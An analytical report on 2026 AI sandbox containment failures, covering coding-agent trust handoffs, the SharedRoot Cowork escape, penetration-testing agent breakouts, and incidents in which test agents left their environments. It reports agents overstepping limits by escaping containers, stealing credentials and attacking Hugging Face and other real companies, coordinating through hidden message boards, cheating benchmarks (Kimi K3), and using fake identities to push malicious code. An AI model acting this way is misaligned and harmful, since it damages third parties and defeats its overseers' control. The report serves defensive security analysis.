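Even when a trust prompt appears on time, the developer agrees only to the folder as it is at that moment, and an agent then spends hours adding files to it. The hook, task file and Python interpreter in Pillar's findings could all appear after the developer had agreed. This is another case of the one-time authorisation check in Rashidi's survey.

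Asking the user for approval again each time would be a poor substitute. Anthropic found that people pay less attention as they get more approval requests, and a question about a Git setting means little to most developers.

### SharedRoot in Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork has stronger isolation than the coding tools because its local sessions run the agent's code in a Linux virtual machine. In July 2026, the company Accomplish AI showed that an agent could still read and change files across the user's Mac, and named the attack SharedRoot. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports the company's findings.

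The researchers connected one folder to a new Cowork session and sent the agent a short message. The agent escaped the virtual machine's restrictions and reached files outside the connected folder, including developers' keys and passwords for servers and cloud services. The Mac showed no permission prompt. Accomplish AI estimates that about 500,000 Mac users running local sessions were exposed.

Two things had to be wrong for this to work:

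- The guest's kernel had a flaw, CVE-2026-46331, in the part of Linux that manages network traffic. It let the agent go from an ordinary user inside the virtual machine to its administrator. On its own this would have given the agent control of the guest and nothing else.
- Cowork shared the Mac's file system with the guest as a writable folder. Only the guest's administrator was supposed to be able to use it. Once the agent had that role, it could reach whatever the logged-in Mac user could reach.

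Anthropic had given the guest's administrator access to the host's files, so anyone who controlled the guest could do nearly as much as someone who controlled the user's account, even though the hypervisor had not failed.

SharedRoot was a failure of both the isolation primitive and the configuration. A correct kernel would have kept the agent from becoming administrator, and a share limited to the connected folder would have left an administrator with nothing new to read. The broad share seems the more important fault. Researchers regularly find Linux flaws that turn an ordinary user into an administrator, so fixing this one would have protected Cowork's users only until someone found the next, whereas narrowing the share would have protected them against all such flaws. According to TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, Accomplish AI also advises sharing only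 the folders that the user has connected.

Linux's developers fixed the kernel flaw in June, a month before Accomplish AI disclosed its findings. TechRadar calls the flaw a zero-day, which is accurate only if the researchers first exploited it before the fix. If they tested Cowork after the fix, the guest was running an outdated kernel, and slow patching was also part of the problem.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative", a label companies use for submissions they do not intend to treat as vulnerabilities. The Next Web gives no reason. Anthropic may have considered the kernel flaw to be Linux's responsibility, but that would not explain the file share, which was Anthropic's own choice. The next version of Cowork runs sessions in the cloud by default, where the agent cannot reach the user's Mac. People who choose local sessions remain exposed unless they tighten the settings themselves,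 for example by restricting the shared folders, and few of Cowork's largely non-technical users are likely to know how.

Anthropic did explain why it rejected a different Cowork report that month, separate from SharedRoot. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes how the security company Armadin attacked the Windows version by sending specially chosen options to the Windows service that manages Cowork's virtual machine. One option let Armadin run commands as the guest's administrator, and another let it replace the list of approved domains with a rule that allowed every domain.

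Anthropic does not regard this as a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run programs on the Windows computer. That is a good answer for containment, since the attack goes into the sandbox from outside and gives a contained agent no way out. The attack would matter if combined with a trust handoff, because an agent that got one command to run on the host could then use the service to remove its own network limits. Armadin worries more broadly that a company's security software may not detect what happens inside a virtual machine on an employee's computer.

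### Penetration-testing agents

Large companies make the products described so far. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined smaller projects: 12 popular open-source agents for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system with permission to find its weaknesses. These agents need containment more than most because they run attack tools and read whatever the target sends back, which gives a hostile target many chances to mislead them.

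In the study, the attacker controls only the target. The attacker first tricks the agent into running a harmful program in its worker, the environment where the agent runs commands, and then tries to reach the computer of the person who started the test. To favor the agents, the researchers switched on every optional sandbox and safety check, replaced default passwords and assumed that operators reset the worker after each job.

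Three of the 12 agents had no operating-system sandbox, so control of the worker was already control of the host. The other nine used Docker containers. The attacker could reach the host in 10 of the 12 cases, including seven of the nine that used Docker. In one of those seven, RedAmon, the attacker reached the host's network but could not run programs on the host. The paper gives the number of cases in which the attacker could run programs on the host as eight in the text and nine in the summary table.

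The escapes that Pasquini and colleagues describe did not depend on new flaws in Docker or Linux. They had two main causes:

- Excessive privileges. Many attack tools need to build unusual network packets, which Docker does not allow by default, so developers gave the containers extra powers. Several went much further than the tools required. Some containers ran in privileged mode, three shared the host's network, and some had access to Docker's control connection, which makes the container almost pointless as a barrier.
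- Weak separation between the worker and the orchestrator, the program that runs the model and issues its commands. In some agents the orchestrator ran directly on the host and accepted requests from the worker without checking who had sent them.

The agent AIRecon combined both problems in a trust handoff that relied on a message instead of a file. Its worker could contact the orchestrator over the host's network, and the orchestrator, which could run code on the host, treated any message that arrived this way as a request from the user. A program in the worker could therefore send the model a request to run code, and the model would run it because the request looked like an instruction from its operator.

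PentestGPT uses Claude Code internally, and its worker could change Claude Code's hook settings. The researchers used this to move from the worker's privileges to the orchestrator's. Cymulate had found a similar weakness in Claude Code itself, but Anthropic's fix for its own sandbox could not protect PentestGPT, whose developers had built a separate sandbox and left the settings file where the worker could change it.

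Seven of the 12 agents also had guardrails, such as a list of forbidden targets. All of these guardrails failed once the attacker controlled the worker, because they checked the commands that the model proposed, while the attacker sent commands directly to the worker. RedAmon, for instance, refuses to attack about 150 sensitive domains, but nothing examined the traffic that left its container.

The researchers found no reliable way to get from the worker to the host in two agents, STRIX and Artemis, even though STRIX gave its containers some extra network privileges. Extra privileges therefore do not always lead to an escape. The two agents also show that a tool of this kind can do its job without exposing the host, so the others could have been designed more carefully.

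These agents need an unusual amount of access, and small teams wrote most of them, so the proportion of escapes should not be applied to commercial products. The study is better evidence of what happens when developers use a secure isolation primitive they have little experience with. All nine teams chose the same mature container system, and in seven cases the settings or code around it exposed the host. Pasquini and most of the other researchers work for Cracken, a security company, but they explain their method in enough detail for others to check the results on open-source code.

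### Closing a trust handoff

A developer can try to stop a handoff at either end. The simplest measure at the sandbox's end is to forbid changes to files that other programs act on. Kalendarov and colleagues recommend protecting an agent's settings file even if it doesn't exist yet, or making the whole settings folder read-only. This works well for a product's own settings, because its developers know where they are, but less well for other programs' settings, as the renamed Git folder showed. A developer may also want the agent to edit build files and task files, since that is part of programming.

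Other defences apply to the programs outside the sandbox. Cohen and colleagues suggest running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent, recording which files the agent wrote, and requiring approval when it changes anything that runs automatically. Running the helpers inside the sandbox is the most thorough of these, because nobody has to predict which file will matter, but it is difficult in an editor with dozens of extensions from different companies. Microsoft wrote the Python extension that Cursor's agent exploited, for example, although Cursor released a fix.

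Pillar's own product monitors for unsandboxed programs running something an agent wrote and records each case. These records would help investigators, especially because nothing unusual would appear in the sandbox's own logs. They might not prevent the damage, because the program may act within a fraction of a second. Pillar says its product would have registered every escape in the series, but it offers no independent test and no figure for false alarms. False alarms could be a problem, because programs on a developer's computer constantly run agent-written code for good reasons.

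Moving the agent to a separate computer or a cloud virtual machine removes most of these handoffs, as long as the operator does not share the developer's files with it. The agent then cannot reach the developer's editor, Git or Docker. But people intend to run the code that coding agents write. Eventually the developer downloads it, or a company's build system compiles and tests it, often with access to passwords for releasing software. Isolation can delay that handoff until it is easier to inspect the code and limit what it can reach, but cannot remove the handoff without making the agent's work useless.

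## The 2026 incidents in which models left their test environments

Researchers found most of the flaws described so far by looking for them. In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed cases in which models escaped without being asked to. Models taking hacking tests reached the internet when they should not have, and some broke into other organisations' systems. These cases are the best public evidence of where real containment failures begin. They are a poor guide to how often ordinary agents escape, because testers usually switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in order to measure what a model can do.

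### OpenAI's test environment

The most serious case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must write a working exploit for a known flaw in a program. Most ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. About 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR investigated the agents' behaviour together with the AI safety group Redwood Research.

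Each agent worked in its own container without direct internet access. Agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let the containers reach Artifactory, a JFrog package mirror that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet. Some other workloads could also use a web cache, which fetched pages for them under centrally set rules.

The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Some of those 198 are probably impossible, and an agent given an impossible task could score only by cheating. When agents later began to discuss their tasks with one another, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

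### The shared credential and the first Artifactory flaws

Many workloads logged in to the Artifactory mirror with the same credential. In May, agents in separate runs began leaving files for one another there, at first to ask for missing data and later to share techniques. The fault was in OpenAI's configuration, not in the software. OpenAI wanted to keep the agents apart but connected them to Artifactory, which, as METR points out, isn't designed to stop its users from seeing each other's activity.

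By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them make Artifactory send requests to websites of their choice. That day, agents in an unrelated workload got past the web cache. They found six Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally published, used them to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service, and sent web requests through it. Like Claude Cowork's proxy, the web cache allowed access to a site that strangers could use for their own purposes, in this case to run programs. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode contributed to the later breach.

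On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renews login tokens to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. They then installed plugins that ran commands on the Artifactory server, and their heavy activity made the server stop working on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the functions the agents had abused, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July.

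The repair held for less than two days. The first three recorded attempts to reach outside websites through the rebuilt server failed, but early on 8 July an agent reached the public bug tracker of an open-source project. OpenAI says the agents used a separate, previously unknown flaw. They also started a new message board by writing messages in folder names, which required only the permissions for installing packages.

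The shared credential was one cause of the June takeover, since exploiting the token flaw required a valid login. OpenAI had removed the credential before the July escape, so it was not a cause of that incident.

Another setting, the server's network rules, probably does count as a configuration failure. The agents used Artifactory to contact a bug tracker, a screenshot service and other sites unrelated to software packages. OpenAI does not describe the rules, but they evidently allowed far more than a package mirror needs. Limiting the server to package registries would have blocked most of these requests, although the agents might have found a registry that would relay their data. The July escape therefore belongs under boundary service and, with less certainty, under configuration.

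### The unexplained step on 9 July

On 9 July an agent gained root access (full administrator control) on what OpenAI calls the parent virtual machine of its sandbox. A second agent independently did the same that night. METR also reports that agents found a way to break out of their containers.

The second agent then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The agent already had root access, so OpenAI was probably enforcing the block from outside the virtual machine. This fits OpenAI's stated aim of controlling each container's network boundary separately from the container. The block worked until the agent bypassed it through Artifactory, which the network rules allowed it to contact.

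OpenAI does not say how either agent got root access. If the agents used a kernel flaw, an isolation primitive failed. If OpenAI had started the containers with excessive privileges, the configuration was at fault. The agents might also have exploited a program that OpenAI wrote to manage the containers, in which case integration code failed.

The gap is noticeable because OpenAI describes several of the Artifactory flaws in some detail and identifies the kernel flaw that agents used ten days later. OpenAI may be withholding details of a weakness that other systems still have, but that is a guess. The outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), does not fill the gap because its agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about the effectiveness of safeguards and the extent of the security compromise. Most of what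 the public knows about which layer failed therefore comes from OpenAI, which says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its main findings.

The missing explanation matters less for the Hugging Face breach than it might seem, because agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory on 8 July, a day before either of these two had root access. They did not need to break the sandbox to get out. The Stack concluded from OpenAI's earlier statements that the sandboxes' design was not the problem. That seems right for the route to the internet, but the technical report shows that part of the sandbox also failed. OpenAI does not describe any escape through a hypervisor.

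### What the agents did at Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose some of their files, including passwords. Other agents developed this into a way to run commands.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They gained root access on at least one production machine and administrator-level access to parts of the system that manages the company's containers, and they copied four private code repositories. They controlled several groups of machines under 13 hours after running their first command on one server. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack.

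OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to steal. METR found that they could already calculate the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, in case it checked how they had obtained them. OpenAI did not run such a check, so these agents could have submitted the answers without attacking anyone.

Hugging Face's weaknesses explain how much damage the agents did, but not how they left OpenAI's environment. The same is true of the weaknesses of a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The agents took over this customer's test application and used it as a base because it gave them a more convenient internet connection than Artifactory did. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the customer had left the application open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform "was not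 compromised in any way". The agents had root access inside the customer's container. Modal's isolation held, but the agents may not have tested it hard, since OpenAI describes no attempt to break out.

### The kernel flaw on 19 July

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. From 9 July, one agent used another unknown flaw to make Artifactory store an attacker's container image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the substituted image. On 13 July, agents used another flaw to run code inside Artifactory and steal the key it uses to sign administrator logins.

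On 19 July, agents noticed that a machine underneath their environment had a recent, publicly known Linux kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362. They downloaded an exploit, adapted it, and used it to escape a container running Artifactory and gain root access on its host. From there they could move to other connected systems.

This was a clear failure of an isolation primitive, and unlike in SandboxEscapeBench, nobody had planted the flaw. It was also a configuration fault if a patched kernel was already available, but OpenAI does not say whether one was or when it had last updated the machine.

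In a separate run on the same day, agents based on another unreleased model found the stolen signing key, which earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read without logging in. They created a new administrator login, then took control of the system that managed OpenAI's research containers. Agents read 956 stored secrets that day, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

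Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes both the theft of secrets and a kernel flaw, but OpenAI's timeline suggests that the flaw did not enable the theft. It dates the reading of the secrets to 14:43 UTC and the first root access through the kernel to 15:59. The theft probably depended more on the leftover key and on how much authority Artifactory's accounts had. OpenAI says that none of these attacks on its own systems contributed to the Hugging Face breach.

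### Missed warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

- Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and to the use of Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
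- On 5 July responders found that someone had taken over Artifactory as an administrator. They repaired the flaw and let the tests resume two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. It connected the breach to its own agents only on 20 July, after investigating a different alert.

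That alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. Between those times, the agents read the secrets and exploited the kernel flaw. One of them solved its assigned challenge three minutes before the shutdown began.

Monitoring does not keep an agent inside a sandbox, so it is not one of the five fault locations, but here it largely determined how long the failure lasted. Each time, OpenAI's staff dealt with the immediate flaw or activity but continued to let agents send requests to a server with internet access, the arrangement that made the flaws useful.

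### Why Artifactory fits neither side of the claim

Artifactory is a JFrog product sold to many companies, not an established isolation layer. It had been through far more real use than a proxy written for one product. OpenAI wrote none of the faulty code, but it chose to put Artifactory where agents could reach it and where it had internet access.

The agents found at least four previously unknown flaws in Artifactory in under three weeks, although by Anthropic's reasoning that much exposure should have made it fairly safe. JFrog confirms that OpenAI had reported a zero-day and says it released a fix for all its customers, pointing them to version 7.161. However, AhnLab's *JFrog Product Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-66384)* lists early releases of 7.161 as still vulnerable to the flaw that the agents used to substitute a container image.

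One likely reason is that few earlier attackers had the same position or aim. These agents could already send requests to Artifactory from inside OpenAI's network, had days to experiment, and were trying to use it as a relay. A product can be exposed to outsiders for years and still face few attacks of this kind.

The severity of a flaw also depended on where the software was placed. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384* lists the image flaw's severity score as only 5.3 out of 10. A flaw that lets a user misdirect a package server may be a moderate problem for an ordinary company, but in OpenAI's environment it could open the only route out. An operator who ranks repairs by severity score could easily postpone fixing it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the image flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 27 August, around the time OpenAI's report came out, so the listing may simply reflect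 what OpenAI's agents did.

In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warned of reports that people were exploiting a different Artifactory flaw, CVE-2026-82329. An AI developer that uses a package mirror like Artifactory as part of its containment therefore depends on how quickly it can update software that criminals are also trying to exploit.

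### Anthropic's review and the open connection at Irregular

OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July, led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The company found three incidents across six runs.

All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests for AI developers, had supplied the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither had noticed.

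- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, whose name matched a real company's web address. It attacked the real company instead, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python users install software. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which exposed credentials that Claude then used to go further into that company's systems.
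- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Claude did not have to break any isolation software, because a configuration fault had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic draws this contrast with OpenAI's case. Testing whether the machines could reach the internet would probably have revealed the fault. The attacks that followed used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords.

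The PyPI case also involved a trust handoff, because other people's computers outside the test ran a package that Claude had written inside it. PyPI's security systems later removed the package.

Anthropic's first count was too low because its search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. In August, the company found a fourth incident in those transcripts, which dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The problem had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months. In a later assessment, Anthropic puts the total at four incidents in seven runs, all in tests built by the same partner. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

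In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave well. In its later assessment, the company now thinks the models acted recklessly and interpreted evidence selectively to justify continuing. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

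OpenAI (2026) said on 4 August that one of its models had also reached the internet during a test at Irregular and broken into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. This is so similar to the Opus 4.7 incident that the two models may have been doing the same exercise. OpenAI added that Irregular had told it about related incidents involving other developers in the same testing environment.

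Meta's case followed within days. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving a model internet access. Meta did not say which model version was involved, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that it was Muse Spark 1.1, and one of them said it had changed the other company's internal systems.

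Six incidents at three developers trace to one supplier's environment, so they are poor evidence that many companies independently make this mistake. They do qualify Anthropic's point that a repair to a shared component reaches everyone who uses it, because a mistake in that component spreads the same way. Here it reached three of the largest AI developers through a supplier they all trusted to run dangerous tests.

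### Kimi K3 and the UK AI Security Institute

Frontier Security, a US startup, announced on 5 August that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had also left its sandbox. The Next Web (2026) reports that the startup was testing the model's defensive skills in a sandbox built on software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). A configuration mistake had left outbound internet access open. Kimi K3 used that access to download the benchmark's answers from GitHub, then read the solution. It exploited no previously unknown flaw and did not break into anyone's systems.

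The organisations disagree about who was responsible. Callahan, in *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark*, reports that Frontier Security blames the model's lack of guardrails and AISI blames the tester's configuration. RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, says the misconfiguration was in AISI's software. If the software leaves the network open unless a user closes it, other testers may have the same open connection. If Frontier Security opened the connection itself, the problem was probably limited to its own tests. Both are configuration faults, and either would have left the connection open even if a better-behaved model had ignored it.

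AISI also had an incident in late July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which staff had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

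AISI says that this was not a sandbox escape, which is correct in the narrow sense. It was still a containment failure, because AISI had authorised the agents to attack only its simulated networks and no technical control restricted them to those networks. The case belongs under configuration because access to a few download sites might have been enough for the agents' legitimate work, although AISI had deliberately chosen the wider access for earlier models and had not reconsidered it. Errors in some task prompts also made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, which may have pushed agents towards other methods.

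AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from the rest of AISI's systems. AISI found that none of the agents tried to break out of these machines, so the lack of an escape is only weak evidence that the machines are secure.

### Ten incidents with four causes

Excluding the smaller crossings at OpenAI in May and June, these disclosures cover ten incidents: two at OpenAI, six in Irregular's tests, one at Frontier Security and one at AISI. The ten incidents have only four separate causes, because both at OpenAI depended on Artifactory and the six in Irregular's tests depended on Irregular's open connection.

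In three of the four incidents, the first fault was an internet connection that was open by mistake or wider than the task needed. In the fourth, it was in a boundary service. As far as the public accounts show, none began with a broken hypervisor or with a bug in a custom proxy like the one Anthropic reported in May. The incidents fit better with the broader idea that the weak point is whatever the operator has to set up, since each organisation chose the settings and decided which services an agent could reach. If Anthropic's claim is about custom code, these incidents do not support it.

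Network failures were more likely to be found than other containment failures. Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which could miss an agent that broke out of a container but stayed inside the company's network. Outsiders can notice an attack on their own systems, as Hugging Face did, but they can't see a breakout that stays inside a laboratory.

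Among these cases, OpenAI's environment is the only one known to have blocked a direct connection, and the only one where agents are known to have broken out of containers. With so few cases, this could be a coincidence, and OpenAI's agents were also unusually persistent. Still, it suggests that the isolation layers elsewhere held mainly because the agents already had an easier way out.

| Incident | First fault | Later faults | Layers that held |
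|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, 8–13 July | Boundary service: unknown flaws in Artifactory. Probably also configuration: the server could contact unrelated sites | Root access in the sandbox's virtual machine, cause unexplained; exposed credentials and software flaws at Hugging Face; a Modal customer's open application | The block on direct outbound connections; Modal's isolation |
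| OpenAI's own systems, 9–19 July (same cause as above) | Boundary service: further unknown flaws in Artifactory | Isolation primitive: kernel flaw CVE-2026-53362. Configuration: a stolen key left readable and accounts with wide authority | No workload is known to have run the substituted container image |
| Irregular's tests: four Anthropic incidents, one OpenAI, one Meta (shared cause) | Configuration: internet connection left open | Trust handoff in the PyPI case; weak security at the organisations attacked | No isolation layer known to have been attacked; PyPI removed the package after about an hour |
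| Kimi K3 at Frontier Security | Configuration: outbound access left open | None reported | No isolation layer known to have been attacked |
| AISI, 25–28 July | Configuration: internet access wider than the task needed, by choice | None that led to known harm | Virtual machines, which no agent tried to escape; a human maintainer who refused the malicious code |

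## What vulnerability databases show

The ten incidents of 2026 had only four separate causes, too few to compare one layer with another. Vulnerability databases list many thousands of flaws, which gives a much larger sample for testing Anthropic's claim. But a flaw gets into a database only after somebody has looked for it, reported it and found an organisation willing to give it a number, and those steps work very differently for a kernel and for one company's proxy.

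### What a CVE record contains

The record for CVE-2026-25725, the Claude Code flaw that let a sandboxed program create a missing settings file, is typical. It gives a short description, the affected versions, a link to Anthropic's advisory and a severity score. OSV's copy adds dates, the name of the organisation that assigned the CVE number, and two standard codes for the type of error. No field identifies which part of a larger system failed, or whether the flaw let a program out of a sandbox. Anyone sorting flaws by layer has to infer the layer from a few sentences of description.

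The organisations that assign CVEs are called numbering authorities, and many are vendors covering their own products. NVIDIA assigned the number for a flaw in its container software, and the Linux kernel's developers do the same for the kernel. GitHub assigned the number for the Claude Code flaw. Each authority decides for itself what deserves a CVE, so a difference between two products' totals may partly reflect how their authorities make that decision.

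### The Linux kernel's 20,000 CVEs

The Linux kernel's developers have an unusually low threshold for assigning CVE numbers. According to the project's policy document, *CVEs*, almost any kernel bug might help an attacker, and developers often cannot tell whether a bug would do so when they fix it. The team is therefore "overly cautious" and assigns a number to any bug fix it identifies as a possible security issue, normally after the fix has reached a stable version of the kernel. It leaves users to work out which flaws matter to them, and warns that many will not.

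On 30 November 2026, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, announced that the Linux kernel team had passed 20,000 CVEs. The first 10,000 took almost two years, until around the end of 2025, and the next 10,000 took about 11 months. Rupture Brief Tech's *Phoronix Reads Greg Kroah-Hartman's Slide as Putting 2026 Linux Kernel Security Fixes* (2026) reports that the accompanying table shows 9,787 CVEs for 2026 and 2,667 for 2025. Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, had shared an earlier version of the table to mark the 10,000th CVE, and explained there that the year is when developers fixed the bug, not when the team assigned the number. The kernel team was the third-largest source of CVEs in 2024 and the largest in 2025, according to LWN's *Kroah-Hartman*.

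Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* quotes a report that the number of CVEs fixed in each release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000 as people used AI models to search the code. Most of the new flaws were low-priority, often in old or obscure drivers, so the kernel did not become several times more dangerous in a year. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who saw security reports rise from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. Tarreau says most of the recent ones are correct, and that duplicate reports from different people now arrive daily.

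Kroah-Hartman checked the raw data behind a claim that a Mythos model had found 79 kernel vulnerabilities, and counted 10 real bug fixes. Some of the other reports described bugs that developers had already fixed, and some did not describe bugs at all. Seven required the victim to open a specially made disk image, which the kernel project's rules do not treat as a security problem, though another project might have given those seven a CVE.

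The policy has critics. In July 2026 the team published 432 CVEs in about two days. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports that Jan Schaumann, a security architect at the internet company Akamai, considered it impractical to review them one by one. In the mailing-list discussion that followed, Peter Gutmann asked whether this was "malicious compliance" (quoted in Meissner 2026), meaning that the developers follow the rules so literally that the result becomes useless. The kernel's total can't show that isolation primitives are weak, because no other component in an AI sandbox has its bugs counted this way.

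### How many kernel flaws attackers have used

Counting only the flaws that attackers have used avoids some of this. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a public list of these flaws. On 26 September 2026 the list had 1,726 entries across all vendors, according to GCVE (2026), a vulnerability-tracking project.

The Linux kernel accounts for few of the flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. stack.watch's *Linux Kernel* shows 12 kernel flaws that CISA had listed by May 2023, and CISA has added more since. Even 100 entries would be only half of one per cent of the kernel's 20,000 CVEs. The comparison is inexact because all 12 early entries got their CVEs before the kernel team took over the numbering, but the share is probably below one per cent on any reasonable count.

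The remaining 99% are not necessarily harmless, because CISA can list only what somebody notices. GCVE's figures suggest that half of the entries joined the list more than eight months after the flaw became public. In June 2026, according to Cal Poly's *US CERT Current Activity* (2026), CISA added a kernel flaw from 2022 that could let a program escape some containers.

CVE-2026-53362, the kernel flaw that OpenAI's agents used on 19 July to escape a container, shows how hard dangerous flaws are to identify in advance. An independent researcher had submitted a proof of concept on 4 July, according to UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*. *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Alsawaf, 2026), published on 23 July before OpenAI had said anything about the flaw, reviewed all 481 kernel CVEs from that month. Alsawaf, who works for the Linux distributor CIQ, spent about $192 running several Claude models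 in stages, with later stages trying to refute the findings of earlier ones. The review concluded that no flaw in the batch was a general emergency, and it set CVE-2026-53362 aside.

The review dismissed the flaw mainly because developers had already fixed it. That is a poor reason, since under the kernel team's policy nearly every kernel CVE has already been fixed. The review also treated a matching flaw in the older internet protocol as harmless, while UW–Madison describes both as ways to gain administrator access. Statistical prediction did no better. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-53362* gives a predicted exploitation chance of 1%, but also confirms that CISA listed the flaw on 27 August, the same day as the Artifactory image flaw.

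OpenAI left open whether a corrected kernel existed when the agents used this flaw, but one probably did, since the kernel team normally waits for a fix before it assigns a CVE number. If so, the escape counts as a configuration fault as well as a failure of the isolation primitive.

Alsawaf's review is more useful for judging how few kernel CVEs concern a sandbox. Alsawaf rated nine of the 481 as serious, some only on systems with unusual settings. One of the nine lets a program in a virtual machine take over the host, but only on machines that use a particular AMD memory-encryption feature. Alsawaf also set aside another KVM flaw, described in the review as real and potentially dangerous to the host, again because developers had already fixed it.

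### Failures that leave no record

Some failures never receive a CVE. When a company repairs a service on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so the company has little reason to request a number. The public learned of the Claude Cowork upload from a security company's article, and of the Vercel firewall flaw from a news report. Anthropic fixed Claude Code's null-byte error without a security notice for Claude Code users. Even a well-studied incident can be hard to match to a CVE. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* counts nine CVEs for Artifactory but finds none publicly linked to the agents' takeover of the server before the Hugging Face attack.

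These gaps mostly hide faults in custom code and settings, so the databases probably undercount these faults. For example, the Linux kernel flaw that SharedRoot used has a CVE, but Anthropic did not treat Claude Cowork's overly broad file share as a vulnerability. Someone who searched only CVE records would find the kernel flaw and could easily miss the file share.

A CVE record may lack a severity score or a list of affected products. The US National Vulnerability Database used to add these to most CVEs. According to noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days*, it now adds them only to priority CVEs and has moved about 29,000 older ones out of the queue. A study that selects flaws by these details will miss many recent ones.

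### Studies that sort flaws by type

Jarkas and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 200 container vulnerabilities by how each attack works, which produced 47 categories across 11 attack vectors, according to *A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (2025). This classification is useful for choosing defences but harder to use as a test of Anthropic's claim, because the same kind of attack can succeed against very different components. Planted file links, for example, worked against both runc and Claude Code. A study of containers also leaves out the proxies and agent programs that the claim compares them with.

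*From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud isolation, cites a study of 59 CVEs in which one setting, a user namespace, blocked seven of nine working exploits. A researcher who treats the missing setting as the fault would classify most of those exploits as configuration failures. Under the rule that a repair must make a component do the job it already had, they remain failures of the isolation primitive, because a user namespace adds a barrier and doesn't repair the existing one.

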